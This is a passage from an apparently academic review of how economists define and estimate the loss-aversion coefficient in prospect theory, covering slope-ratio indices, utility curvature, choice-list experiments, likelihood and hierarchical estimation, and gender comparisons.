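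The same breadth makes the definition hard to apply to data. Bowman and colleagues' condition left 34 of the 48 students unclassified, and Neilson's left 31. Only one student was gain seeking by the first definition and two by the second. For most students, the answer depended on which loss one compared with which gain.

The strict conditions also conflict with the usual formula for utility. If utility for gains is a power function with an exponent below 1, its slope grows without limit as the gain approaches zero, so no value of λ can satisfy either strict condition over the whole curve. Yet Abdellaoui and colleagues found that this kind of function fitted their data very well. Some students could meet the strict conditions only because the outcomes in the experiment stopped short of zero. I would therefore not read a strict index below 1 as evidence against loss aversion.

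Of the other definitions, Köbberling and Wakker's always gives a classification. Abdellaoui and colleagues favour it in principle because a person has only one slope ratio at zero, but in their data it relied on the smallest amounts, where rounding and response errors have the greatest effect. Wakker and Tversky's definition uses the whole range of amounts but needs slopes, which are sensitive to error. When the researchers stopped allowing for response errors, the number of students classified as loss averse under this definition fell from 30 to 16, compared with a fall from 39 to 31 under Kahneman and Tversky's.

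Comparing totals is therefore the most practical definition for classifying people in an experiment like this, as long as the researcher reports the amounts. It left one student unclassified, and the middle half of its values lay between 1.19 and 2.34. Its weakness is that curvature affects it whenever the value functions for gains and losses curve differently, as they did for most of these students.

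Agreeing on a definition would not remove all the disagreement between studies. In 2002, Ulrich Schmidt and Stefan Traub used Wakker and Tversky's definition and found that 33% of people were loss averse and 24% were gain seeking. By the same definition, 63% of people in Cachan were loss averse and 13% were gain seeking.

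## Köbberling and Wakker's index: the ratio of slopes at the reference point

Köbberling and Wakker's slope ratio at zero is the only one of the five definitions Abdellaoui and colleagues applied in Cachan that measures loss aversion at a single point on the utility curve. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler had suggested something similar in 1995, in a paper on why stocks have earned so much more than bonds. Abdellaoui and colleagues describe that suggestion as an informal version of the definition Köbberling and Wakker made precise ten years later.

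The proposal starts from a basic utility function u, which describes how a person values money before loss aversion comes in. Loss aversion then multiplies the utility of every loss by λ:

U(x) = u(x) for gains, and U(−x) = λ · u(−x) for losses.

Basic utility u may curve on either side of zero, but at zero it must have the same slope, u′(0), from the left and from the right. The slope of U is then λ · u′(0) just below zero and u′(0) just above it, so the ratio of the first to the second is λ. If λ is 2, U has a kink at zero, and a tiny loss hurts twice as much as an equally tiny gain pleases.

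The unit of money does not affect this ratio. Counting in cents instead of dollars divides both slopes by 100, and the 100 cancels.

### Splitting a refusal into three parts

Wakker (2010), in *Prospect theory for decision under risk*, names utility curvature, sensitivity to probabilities and loss aversion as the three components of risk attitude. Each has its own symbol in the value of a mixed prospect with a gain of x and a loss of y:

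w+(p)u(x) + λ · w−(1 − p)u(−y).

An experimenter can estimate u, w+, w− and λ in stages. Choices among gains give w+ and the part of u above zero. Choices among losses give w− and the shape of u below zero, because λ multiplies the value of every loss and so cancels. A prospect that mixes gains and losses then gives λ.

Suppose someone is indifferent to an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, so the gain has to be twice the loss. Earlier choices have shown that u(200) is 164.8 and u(−100) is −95.2, on a scale where the first cent is worth 0.01. The weights of an even chance are 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses. Then

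λ = (0.42 × 164.8) / (0.45 × 95.2) ≈ 1.62.

The required ratio of 2 is the product of about 1.15 from curvature, 1.07 from the decision weights and 1.62 from loss aversion. An analyst who took 2 as the loss-aversion coefficient would attribute all three effects to loss aversion. Köbberling and Wakker hold that loss aversion causes a considerable part of the risk aversion people commonly show, and testing that claim requires separating the effects in this way.

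### Comparing two people through their choices

Köbberling and Wakker's main theorem shows how to compare people's indices through observed choices. Under prospect theory, the comparison is simplest for two people who agree in every choice among gains and every choice among losses. They then share a basic utility and both weighting functions, so they can differ only in λ.

For any mixed prospect, let G be the weighted utility of its gains and L the weighted basic disutility of its losses. A prefers the prospect to no bet if G > λ_A · L, and B does if G > λ_B · L. If λ_B is larger than λ_A, A accepts every prospect that B accepts, plus those for which G/L lies between the two indices. B is therefore more loss averse than A exactly when B accepts only some of the mixed prospects that A accepts, and checking this does not require estimating a utility function.

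People's basic utilities usually differ in curvature, and when they do, the index no longer predicts who will take a given bet. For example, with equal decision weights, someone with linear basic utility and an index of 2 accepts an even chance of winning $250 or losing $100, because the gain counts for 250 and the loss for 200. Someone with an index of 1.5, who is less loss averse by this measure, refuses the same bet if a gain of $250 has a basic utility of only 143, because the loss counts for 150.

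### Why unequal powers break the index

With exponents below 1, the power function is infinitely steep at zero, so the ratio of slopes there is undefined. If gains and losses have the same exponent, the limit of the ratio at zero can serve as the index instead. This limit is λ, because the ratio is λ at every nonzero amount.

This workaround fails when the exponents differ. Suppose U(x) = x^0.8 for gains and U(−x) = −2 · x^0.9 for losses, with x in dollars. The ratio of total disutility to total utility is then 2 · x^0.1, and the ratio of slopes is 2.25 · x^0.1, so both depend on x.

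| Amount | Total disutility divided by total utility | Slope for losses divided by slope for gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| $1 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| $100 | 3.17 | 3.57 |
| $10,000 | 5.02 | 5.65 |

Both ratios approach zero as the amount approaches zero. Köbberling and Wakker's index is therefore zero, the most extreme gain seeking possible, for a person who gives losses more weight than equal gains at every amount above a tenth of a cent. Swapping the exponents makes the index infinite, even though losses then weigh less than equal gains at amounts above $1,024.

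The λ of 2 in this example is only the ratio at one dollar. If the analyst enters the same choices in cents, λ is 1.26, and in hundreds of dollars it is 3.17. In general, switching to a unit c times smaller multiplies λ by c^(α − β), where α is the exponent for gains and β the one for losses.

λ also depends on the unit of money in real data. In an experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries, power utility with separate exponents gave a λ of 2.36 when the analysts expressed all amounts as fractions of the largest prize. In euros, λ was 1.01, and in Thai baht, at 20 to the euro, it was 0.48. The same students would be classified as loss averse, neutral or gain seeking, depending on the unit. The drop from euros to baht implies that the exponent for losses was about 0.25 higher than the one for gains.

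The usual solution is to force the exponents to be equal. al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami (2008), in *A note on the utility function under prospect theory*, justify this restriction by proving that preference homogeneity and loss aversion together require power utility with identical exponents and identical weighting functions. Preference homogeneity means that multiplying all of a prospect's outcomes by some number multiplies its certainty equivalent by the same number. The Barcelona students who gambled at €3 but took the sure loss at €60 violated homogeneity, so the restricted model can't describe their choices.

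### Exponential utility

A different formula for u removes the difficulty without forcing gains and losses to curve alike. The exponential version is

u(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α for gains, and u(−x) = −(1 − e^(−βx))/β for losses.

Positive values of α and β make utility concave for gains and convex for losses. The slope is e^(−αx) at a gain of x and e^(−βx) at a loss of x. Both equal 1 at zero, whatever α and β are, so u is smooth there and the slope ratio of U is λ. Changing the currency changes α and β, which are rates per unit of money, but not λ. The logarithmic function that Bouchouicha and Vieider fitted to large stakes has the same advantage.

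Dividing by α and β is essential because, as Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues point out in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory*, a researcher who leaves out the division will report λ multiplied by α/β. If α = 0.004 and β = 0.002 per dollar, and the slope ratio at zero is 2, a researcher who divides will report a coefficient of 2 and one who doesn't will report 4, even though both fit the same choices equally well.

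Even with the division, λ does not give the relative weight of losses at every amount. In this example, the ratio of total disutility to total utility is 2.02 at $10, 2.20 at $100 and 3.52 at $1,000. The ratio keeps growing towards 4 because utility for gains flattens faster than utility for losses.

### Resting an index on amounts near zero

People's answers are least informative for small amounts, as the results from Cachan showed. One remedy is to fit a smooth curve to moderate amounts and calculate its slopes at zero. This reduces the noise, but the estimated slopes then depend on the formula used to extrapolate.

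Balcombe and colleagues have a more basic complaint. They construct two utility functions that are practically identical but have indices of 1 and 2. Both value gains at face value. In one, a loss of x has a disutility of 2x. In the other it has a disutility of

2x − x · e^(−sx),

where s is a very large number. The slope of this second curve is 1 at zero, so it has no kink and its index is 1. If s is 1,000 per dollar, however, the two disutilities already differ by less than 0.003% at a loss of one cent. No experiment with money could tell these two people apart, yet one is strongly loss averse by Köbberling and Wakker's definition and the other is not loss averse at all.

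The example is correct, but it needs a basic utility function whose slope doubles within a tenth of a cent. If basic utility is nearly straight over small sums, as economists normally assume, the ratio at zero also applies to bets of practical size. In the exponential example, it was off by only 1% at $10. With straight-line utility and equal weights, an index just above 1.1 is enough to explain why someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, the bet in Rabin's result. So the index is useful for modest stakes if basic utility is nearly straight over that range, which the definition does not require.

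### Larger losses and other reference points

Sun (2009), in *Loss Aversion in Prospect Theory*, objects that a ratio at zero captures loss aversion only locally, when loss aversion should describe the whole curve. Sun would replace the single number with a function, λ(x) = U′(−x)/U′(x), which is the slope ratio in Wakker and Tversky's definition. Köbberling and Wakker's index is the limit of this function as x approaches 0. The index determines the function's other values only if basic utility has mirror-image curvature for gains and losses.

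Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, also lets the ratio vary. In this model the reference point is the outcome that maximises a penalised form of utility, and the condition for a maximum gives a ratio of the slope at some loss to the slope at some gain. As both outcomes approach the reference point, this ratio approaches Köbberling and Wakker's index. But the model weights losses by 1/λ, so a larger λ reduces the penalty on losses. This is the reverse of its role in prospect theory, so the shared formula is a poor reason to treat the two coefficients as measures of the same thing.

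A simpler answer to Sun is that λ multiplies all losses equally, and any further change in the ratio belongs to curvature. The economist Jonathan Shalev built a model on this idea in 2002. For an outcome x below a reference point r, utility is

u(x) − λ · [u(r) − u(x)].

If r and u(r) are both zero, this equals (1 + λ)u(x), so a Shalev coefficient of 1 corresponds to a Köbberling and Wakker index of 2. *A preference foundation for constant loss aversion* (Peters, 2010) sets out the conditions on choices that hold exactly when this formula does. "Constant" here means that the multiplier is the same for every loss and does not change when the reference point moves.

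The second assumption is much more demanding than the first. One of Peters's conditions concerns prospects whose outcomes all lie between two reference points, so that they are losses relative to the higher point and gains relative to the lower one. A person's preference between such prospects must be the same whichever reference point applies. Kahneman and Tversky made this comparison in their problems about first receiving 1,000 or 2,000, and the majority choice changed with the reference point. Decision weights below one half could account for the change even with linear utility, but Peters leaves out probability weighting, partly for convenience.

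Constant loss aversion also conflicts with diminishing sensitivity if the reference point can be anywhere. The basic utility u would have to be convex below every reference point and concave above it. Between any two reference points, u would then be both convex and concave, so it would have to be linear. Köbberling and Wakker avoid the problem by keeping the reference point fixed. An analyst who wants the same u and the same λ to apply as people's circumstances change has to give up diminishing sensitivity or let u move with the reference point.

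### Decision weights and the convention at zero

Sun's other objection is that the index ignores decision weights. Under the 1992 theory, people dislike a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount more as that amount grows if the slope ratio exceeds w+(1/2)/w−(1/2) at every amount. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, that threshold is 0.927. A person with those weights, linear utility for gains and for losses, and an index of 0.95 would refuse every such bet, yet would be classified as gain seeking because the index is below 1. Schmidt and Zank therefore hold that loss aversion in the 1992 theory depends on both the weighting functions and the utility function.

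Which view is better depends on what the coefficient is for. If the aim is to predict who refuses coin tosses, the coefficient should include the decision weights. But those weights play no part when people gain and lose things for certain, as when they trade goods. If the coefficient included them, the same person could count as loss averse in one setting and not in the other, even though a loss hurts just as much in both. Köbberling and Wakker designed their decomposition to separate the decision weights from how much a loss hurts.

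The smoothness of basic utility is harder to defend with evidence, because choices reveal only U. If an analyst doubles u for every loss and halves λ, U stays the same and so does every predicted choice. Balcombe and colleagues stress that λ therefore has no definite value until someone adopts a rule for scaling u. Köbberling and Wakker scale u so that its two slopes match at zero. Tversky and Kahneman implicitly scaled it so that gaining and losing one unit of money have equal basic utility in absolute terms. In the exponential example, matching the slopes at zero gives a λ of 2, while matching the basic utilities at $100 gives 2.20.

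Köbberling and Wakker's rule has the advantage of not requiring a choice of amount or currency. It also makes sense if u represents what money is worth to someone for its own sake, since the usefulness of money doesn't change abruptly at their current wealth. The argument is weaker if curvature comes from how people perceive numbers. People could be extremely sensitive to the first few cents on either side of zero, as a power function implies, and then there may be no finite slopes to match.

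### Averaging over the amounts that matter

Balcombe and colleagues propose a global index instead. They calculate the ratio of total disutility to total utility at each amount, then take a geometric mean of these ratios that gives more weight to the amounts that matter most to the people in the study. The researcher chooses the weights after estimating the utility function.

They tried this with 384 farmers in central Ghana, who each made 32 choices involving gains and losses of up to 1,000 cedis (about $200, or roughly a year's income for these farmers). Farmers received soap, candles or sweets according to the outcome of one choice, but never had to pay for a loss. Power utility with separate exponents for gains and losses fitted best, and the mean exponents were 0.50 for gains and 0.70 for losses. For a farmer with those exponents, Köbberling and Wakker's index is zero.

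| Amounts used for the comparison | Mean index | Farmers with an index above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cedis only | 0.76 | 8% |
| Weighted, averaging 500 cedis | 0.92 | 18% |
| Weighted, averaging 1,000 cedis | 1.06 | 71% |
| Weighted, averaging 2,000 cedis | 1.21 | 95% |

Balcombe and colleagues prefer the weights that average 1,000 cedis, and conclude that most of the farmers were mildly loss averse. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the weights. For power utility, the weighted mean equals the ratio at a single amount, the weighted geometric mean of the amounts, which is about 600 cedis under the preferred weights. Researchers who average therefore still have to pick a point on the curve, as Balcombe and colleagues largely acknowledge. The merit of averaging is that they have to say which stakes the index describes.

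Exponential utility, fitted to the same choices with separate curvature for gains and losses, gave a mean λ of 1.63, with 92% of the farmers above 1. But it fitted the choices clearly worse than power utility did, and Balcombe and colleagues decline to prefer it merely because its results are less ambiguous.

A global index also has a drawback, because it counts differences in curvature as loss aversion. If λ is 1 in the exponential example, the person has no kink at zero, but the disutility of losing $1,000 is still 1.76 times the utility of gaining $1,000. Köbberling and Wakker would attribute this entire difference to basic utility. The 1.76 is the more useful number for deciding whether to insure a $1,000 loss, but it is misleading for explaining why people refuse small bets, because the person in this example would take almost any small bet with a positive average return if the decision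 weights were equal.

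## Fitting curvature and loss aversion together from choice lists

Every index of loss aversion requires some estimate of the utility curve, but few applied researchers have time for interviews as long as those in Cachan, so most use choice lists. Each row offers two prospects, and one becomes more attractive relative to the other from row to row. The researcher notes the row at which a person switches, assumes formulas for utility and decision weights, and looks for the parameters that fit. λ is the value that best fits the mixed choices, given the curvature and weights estimated from the other choices, so errors in those estimates carry over into λ.

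The simplest lists do not account for curvature. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025), a market experiment, participants accepted or refused gambles with different possible losses. If utility is linear and the decision weights are equal, someone who will risk losing up to 5 to win 10 has a λ of 2. A consistent person switches no more than once in such a list, but 27.5% of participants switched more than once in one list and 28.8% in the other.

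### From a switching row to an interval for λ

Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010), in *Risk and Time Preferences*, ruled out multiple switches by asking only for the row at which a person would change from option A to option B. This produces a usable answer from everyone, including people who would have contradicted themselves if choosing row by row. The 181 participants, in nine Vietnamese villages, completed three lists with 35 rows in total, and a random draw decided which row counted for real money.

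The model gives gains and losses the same exponent and the same weighting function, a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

If γ is 1, decision weights equal probabilities. If it is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

In the first list, with amounts in thousands of dong, option A is a 30% chance of 40 and otherwise 10. Option B is a 10% chance of a prize that grows from 68 to 1,700, and otherwise 5. Someone who switches in row 7, where the prize reaches 150, could have linear utility and undistorted weights. A utility exponent of 0.4 with a γ of 0.4 fits that switch just as well, because curvature makes the large prize less attractive while overweighting its 10% chance makes it more attractive.

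The second list separates curvature from probability weighting. Option A pays 40 with a 90% chance and 30 otherwise. Option B has a 70% chance of a prize that grows from 54 to 130 down the list, and pays 5 otherwise. The large prize is now likely, so distorted weights make option B less attractive, just as curvature does. A switch in row 7 of this list is consistent with an exponent of 0.8 and a γ of 0.6, or with an exponent of 0.4 and a γ of 1. On the grid of values that Tanaka and colleagues used, only an exponent of 0.7 with a γ of 0.7 fits a switch in row 7 of both lists.

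The third list has mixed prospects at even odds. The model uses the same decision weight for the gain and the loss, so the weight cancels. If α is the exponent for gains and β the exponent for losses, a person is indifferent when

λ = (G_B^α − G_A^α) / (L_B^β − L_A^β),

where G and L are the possible gain and loss in each option. Tanaka and colleagues assume that α = β. With an exponent of 0.6, close to the average in their experiment, the list gives these intervals:

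| Row | Option A: win or lose | Option B: win or lose | λ of a person who switches here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 or 4 | 30 or 21 | below 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 or 4 | 30 or 21 | 0.20 to 1.38 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 30 or 21 | 1.38 to 1.71 |
| 4 | 1 or 4 | 30 or 16 | 1.71 to 2.25 |
| 5 | 1 or 8 | 30 or 16 | 2.25 to 3.73 |
| 6 | 1 or 8 | 30 or 14 | 3.73 to 4.82 |
| 7 | 1 or 8 | 30 or 11 | 4.82 to 9.13 |

Researchers often replace each interval with its midpoint. A person who switches in row 2 then gets a λ of 0.79 and counts as gain seeking, although a λ of 1.3 would produce the same switch. The intervals near the end of the list are so wide that a few people who switch late can raise the average considerably.

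Tanaka and colleagues chose the amounts so that the intervals would hardly depend on the exponent. For row 4, the interval is 1.88 to 2.31 with an exponent of 0.2 and 1.71 to 2.42 with an exponent of 1. They report a mean exponent of 0.59 in the southern villages and 0.63 in the northern ones, a mean γ of 0.74 in both regions and a mean λ of 2.63. λ was lower in richer villages. But none of the lists contained only losses, so a difference between villages in the curvature of utility for losses could also have appeared as a difference in λ.

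### Adding lists of losses

In *Prospect theory in experiments*, Bocquého, Jacob and Brunette (2020) measured that curvature instead of assuming it. In October 2017, 191 students at the University of Strasbourg completed the three original lists and a reversed version, with the sign of every amount switched. They also completed both versions with all amounts doubled.

Each student received €17 to cover possible losses, plus €5 for attending. One choice from the original lists and one from the reversed lists counted for payment. The researchers kept the numbers used in Vietnam but paid in an experimental currency worth half a cent per unit. The most anyone could win or lose in the undoubled mixed lists was therefore 30 units, or 15 cents. In Vietnam, the same 30 stood for 30,000 dong, at least a day's pay for a harvest worker.

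| | Original lists | Original, doubled | Reversed lists | Reversed, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent | 0.65 (gains) | 0.69 (gains) | 0.76 (losses) | 0.84 (losses) |
| Mean γ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mean λ, one exponent | 2.46 | 2.76 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Median λ, one exponent | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Mean λ, separate exponents | 8.43 | 7.47 | 3.37 | 7.66 |
| Median λ, separate exponents | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

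On average, utility was convex for losses but less curved than for gains. At the mean exponents for the smaller stakes, the second 100 lost adds 31% less disutility than the first, and the second 100 gained adds 43% less utility than the first. At those stakes, 72% of students had S-shaped utility (concave for gains and convex for losses), and 16% had concave utility for both. Bocquého and colleagues cite a similar gap in a 2017 study by Bougherara and colleagues, which used the same kind of lists with French farmers and found exponents of 0.60 for gains and 0.66 for losses.

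These exponents imply much stronger curvature than most of the trade-off studies found. Part of the reason may be that the formula for the decision weights has only one parameter. If it fits people's true weights badly, some of the error ends up in the fitted exponent.

Even the difference between 0.65 and 0.76 changes λ considerably. For a student who switches in row 4 of the original mixed list, λ lies between 1.70 and 2.26 if the exponent is 0.65 for both gains and losses, but between 1.12 and 1.52 if the exponent for losses is 0.76. For a student with exponents of 0.5 for gains and 1.2 for losses, λ lies between 0.13 and 0.20, and swapping the two exponents moves it to between 23 and 29.

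Values like these explain why the mean and median λ moved in opposite directions when Bocquého and colleagues dropped reflection. In the original lists at the smaller stakes, the mean rose from 2.46 to 8.43 because a few students had two- or three-digit values, while the median fell from 1.60 to 1.08. The share of students with a λ above 1 fell from 69% to 52% in these lists and from 76% to 50% with doubled amounts.

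Bocquého and colleagues conclude that assuming reflection inflates the proportion of loss-averse people, but they calculated λ in the experimental currency, and λ depends on the unit of money when the exponents differ. For the student who switches in row 4 with exponents of 0.65 and 0.76, λ is between 2.0 and 2.7 in euros, higher than with equal exponents. Their results show that λ is very sensitive to the assumption of reflection, but the direction of the change depends partly on an arbitrary choice of currency.

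### The mixed list in reverse

λ also fell by more than half, on average, when students answered the reversed mixed list. Bocquého and colleagues checked whether the different exponent for losses was responsible by recalculating λ in the reversed list with the exponent for gains. The mean was still only 1.34, and the share of students with a λ above 1 was 36%, compared with 69% in the original list. They call this a pure framing effect.

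The pattern of switching suggests a less interesting explanation. Reversing the list turns the bounds for λ into their reciprocals, so switching in the same row implies a very different λ. The table gives the intervals for λ with an exponent of 0.6 and the share of students who switched in each row at the smaller stakes.

| Row | λ, original list | Students | λ, reversed list | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
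| 1 | below 0.20 | 8% | above 4.9 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.20 to 1.38 | 24% | 0.73 to 4.9 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.38 to 1.71 | 22% | 0.58 to 0.73 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.71 to 2.25 | 15% | 0.45 to 0.58 | 22% |
| 5 | 2.25 to 3.73 | 16% | 0.27 to 0.45 | 10% |
| 6 | 3.73 to 4.82 | 7% | 0.21 to 0.27 | 3% |
| 7 | 4.82 to 9.13 | 1% | 0.11 to 0.21 | 1% |
| Never | above 9.13 | 7% | below 0.11 | 7% |

Someone with a λ of 2 should switch in row 4 of the original list and row 2 of the reversed one. Everyone with a λ between 0.73 and 4.9 should switch in row 2 of the reversed list, but only 30% of students did. The two distributions are very similar, and reversing the mixed list had no significant effect on how many left-hand options students chose.

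Some of these answers contradict each other whatever the value of λ. In row 2 of the original list, 68% of students preferred an even chance of winning or losing 4 to an even chance of winning 30 or losing 21. In row 2 of the reversed list, 64% preferred an even chance of winning 21 or losing 30 to an even chance of winning or losing 4. At least 32% must have made both choices, which together rank winning 21 or losing 30 above winning 30 or losing 21, even though the second bet has a larger gain and a smaller loss. With doubled amounts, at least 42% must have made both choices.

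No exponents or decision weights in prospect theory can reconcile those two choices. Bocquého and colleagues think the effect is too strong to be response error alone, and they are right if errors are random. But a habit of switching a few rows down, whichever way the list runs, would produce the same pattern, and with at most 15 cents at stake, students had little reason to look more closely. If students had this habit, even the 2.46 from the original list partly reflects how the rows were arranged.

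### Using one probability throughout

The method of Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008) is a compromise between assuming a formula for everything and measuring the whole utility curve point by point. The experimenter measures several certainty equivalents at the same probability, which leaves only one unknown decision weight for gains and one for losses, so the method needs no formula for decision weights.

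For an even chance of losing x or a smaller amount y, the equivalent sure loss c satisfies

c^β = y^β + w−(1/2) · (x^β − y^β).

The exponent β and the weight are the only unknowns. As with the 1992 data, only questions in which some loss is certain can separate them. A least-squares fit then finds the pair of values whose predictions are closest to a person's answers. The same procedure with gains gives α and w+(1/2).

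Linking the two sides takes only one more indifference. If an even chance of winning G or losing L is as good as no bet, then

λ = w+(1/2) · G^α / (w−(1/2) · L^β).

In the 2008 experiment, the median λ was 2.61. Unlike Tanaka and colleagues' lists, the method does not force the two exponents to be equal, and their medians were 0.86 for gains and 1.06 for losses. With these exponents, the ratio of the disutility of losing an amount to the utility of gaining it grows by 58% each time the amount rises tenfold, so the median λ cannot describe loss aversion at every stake.

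If a researcher asks only one mixed question, the estimate of λ depends heavily on the answer. Someone who understates by 10% the loss they would accept appears about 12% more loss averse.

### Maximum likelihood and the error term

Tanaka and colleagues' intervals treat every answer as exact. Maximum likelihood estimation assumes instead that people sometimes choose the option they value less, especially when the two options are close. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, write the probability of choosing the right-hand option as

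Φ((V_R − V_L)/μ),

where V_R and V_L are the values of the two options and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is one half when the options are equally good and approaches 1 as the right-hand option becomes better. The noise parameter μ determines how quickly it rises. A large μ makes choices almost random, and a μ near zero makes errors rare. For each set of parameters, a computer calculates the probability of every choice a person made and multiplies them together. The estimate is the set with the highest product.

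Suppose someone accepts an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but refuses an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. Assume linear utility, weights of one half and a μ of 50. If λ is 1.5, the first bet has a value of 25, so the probability of accepting it is 0.69. The second has a value of zero, so the probability of refusing it is 0.50. The probability of both choices is the product, 0.35. It falls to 0.26 if λ is 2.5 and is highest, at 0.36, when λ is 1.75.

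Two choices reveal little, as the narrow gap between 0.35 and 0.36 shows. Researchers therefore need either many choices from each person or choices pooled across many people.

Adding an error term also makes choices among losses informative about λ. Without errors, λ cancels in such a choice, but with errors it multiplies the utility difference between the options and so affects how often people are predicted to choose the worse one. For example, if the basic utilities of two loss prospects differ by 10 and μ is 20, the predicted share of choices for the better one is 69% when λ is 1 and 84% when λ is 2. Harrison and Swarthout point out that this makes it possible in principle to estimate λ without mixed prospects, provided that gains and losses share the same basic utility function.

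If people simply take more care over losses, their more consistent choices can look like loss aversion in a model with the same μ for gains and losses. Mixed choices provide more direct evidence of loss aversion, but a joint fit also uses choices that involve only gains or only losses.

The estimates also depend on the limits an analyst places on the parameters. *Theory as data compression* restricts both exponents to values between 0 and 1, so the fit can't detect concave utility for losses even if it is there. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* cites a 2025 study that set no upper limit and estimated an exponent of 0.975 for losses, which makes utility almost linear.

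### Whether students treated losses as losses

Harrison and Swarthout used maximum likelihood to compare prospect theory with four other models. They gave 100 choices each to 177 undergraduates and 94 business students at Georgia State University, and paid each person for one choice drawn at random. Sixteen of the choices involved only losses and 16 were mixed. They provided money to cover the losses, and net prizes were at most $70 for undergraduates and $750 for business students.

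Harrison and Swarthout imposed the same exponent on gains and losses because Köbberling and Wakker's index otherwise becomes zero or infinite. Rank-dependent utility, which has decision weights but no reference point, was the best single description of the students' choices, ahead of prospect theory. Most students seem to have added each loss to the money they had received and considered only the total. To them, receiving $70 and then losing $35 is the same as receiving $35. Harrison and Swarthout call this finding "devastating" to the direct application of prospect theory to these students.

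If students treat every outcome as a gain, the λ fitted to their choices does not measure loss aversion. But this problem may be mostly limited to laboratories where the experimenter pays for the losses. Support for prospect theory was greater when students had earned the money they could lose, as one would expect if people see an outcome as a loss only when the money feels like their own. The delay in the Barcelona experiment was also meant to make the money feel like the participants' own.

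### Estimating individuals and groups together

Even with 100 choices, a person's maximum likelihood estimate can be far off. A hierarchical model reduces this problem by assuming that each person's parameters come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. In the Bayesian version, the researcher starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the choices. The result is a range with probabilities attached instead of a single best value.

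Suppose that λ varies across a group with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One person's own choices point to a λ of 4, but with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate is

(4/1² + 1.8/0.5²) / (1/1² + 1/0.5²) = 2.24.

The group gets more weight here because the individual's choices give such an imprecise estimate. If the individual's standard error were 0.2, the combined estimate would be 3.70. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory* applies the hierarchical idea without a full Bayesian analysis. It reports significantly more reliable estimates for individuals than other common methods produce.

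Such a model would have pulled the three-digit coefficients from Strasbourg toward the rest of the group. It also does the same to estimates for people who really are unusual, and it cannot correct a bias that the whole group shares, such as a habit of switching near the same row.

### Recovering known parameters

A real person's true λ is unknown, so researchers can test a fitting method on simulated choices instead. They choose the parameter values, simulate choices with some error, fit the model and check whether the estimates match the values they chose. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers did this in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (2011). They found that, without particular constraints on the parameters, prospect theory can produce loss aversion without λ, the parameter meant to represent it.

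A difference between the exponents can look like loss aversion. Suppose that λ is 1, the exponent for gains is 0.7 and the exponent for losses is 0.8. The disutility of losing $100 is then 1.58 times the utility of gaining $100. For amounts between $50 and $200, the ratio stays between 1.48 and 1.70. If the person's answers over that range are somewhat inconsistent, fitting the model may not distinguish them from someone with equal exponents and a λ of 1.58.

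Researchers usually constrain the exponents for gains and losses to be equal. λ then accounts for the whole difference between gains and losses, which makes its estimate more stable. But the estimate can still be wrong, since people such as the students in Cachan and Strasbourg often have different exponents. In the example, the constrained model would give a λ near 1.58 for a person whose true λ is 1. That figure would still predict bets of about $100 reasonably well, so the constraint harms predictions over a narrow range less than it harms explanations of why people refuse bets.

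How well a fit recovers the parameters also depends on the questions subjects are asked. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* finds that some values of prospect theory's parameters are easier to recover than others, that the parameters affect one another's recovery, and that these problems differ between experimental designs. *Theory as data compression* (2026) applies a similar test to whole models and finds that an unbalanced set of lotteries can make one model easier to recover than another.

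Mixed bets over a much wider range of stakes would help separate λ from the exponents. For the invented person with a λ of 1, the ratio of disutility to utility rises from 1.26 at $10 to 2.00 at $1,000, whereas equal exponents would keep it constant. The losses in Tanaka and colleagues' mixed list range only from 4 to 21, which is too narrow to show much of that difference.

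## One dataset, four definitions and contradictory gender differences

An error in λ matters little when comparing two groups if it is the same in both. But if the groups also differ in how they value gains, which one looks more loss averse can depend on the definition of loss aversion. Bouchouicha and colleagues showed this in 2019 using choices by 2,939 students in 30 countries. Women were more loss averse than men by one common definition, less so by two others, and no different by a fourth.

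### One mixed prospect per student

The students answered identical choice lists in every country, and the 2019 analysis used only the prospects with even odds. The lists gave a certainty equivalent for each prospect that had only gains or only losses. For the single mixed prospect, students chose between nothing and an even chance of winning €20 or losing an amount that fell from €20 to €3 down the list. The row at which a student began to accept the bet gave ℓ, the largest loss the student would accept.

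The list could hardly detect gain seeking, because it had no row for someone willing to risk more than €20 to win €20. At the end, a random draw selected either the gain tasks or the loss tasks, then one decision to play for real. The losses were not fully the students' own, because students who had to play a prospect with losses first received an amount equal to the largest possible loss. Anyone who added the two together would not have seen a loss at all. Zank (2007), in *On the Paradigm of Loss Aversion*, and most other theorists in this field assume that people don't do this, because they fix the reference point at zero.

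### Four formulas from one equation

Write π+ and π− for the decision weights of an even chance of a gain and of a loss. Let v(20) be the basic utility of gaining €20 and v(ℓ) the basic disutility of losing ℓ, before λ multiplies it. At the largest acceptable loss the two parts of the bet balance:

π+ · v(20) = λ · π− · v(ℓ).

Rearranging gives

λ = (π+/π−) · (v(20)/v(ℓ)).

The gain-only and loss-only choices supply the weights and curves, so λ is the only unknown. Each of the four definitions is this formula with different restrictions.

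| Definition | Restriction | λ | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 prospect theory | None | (π+/π−) · v(20)/v(ℓ) | No significant difference |
| 1979 prospect theory | π+ = π− | v(20)/v(ℓ) | Less loss averse |
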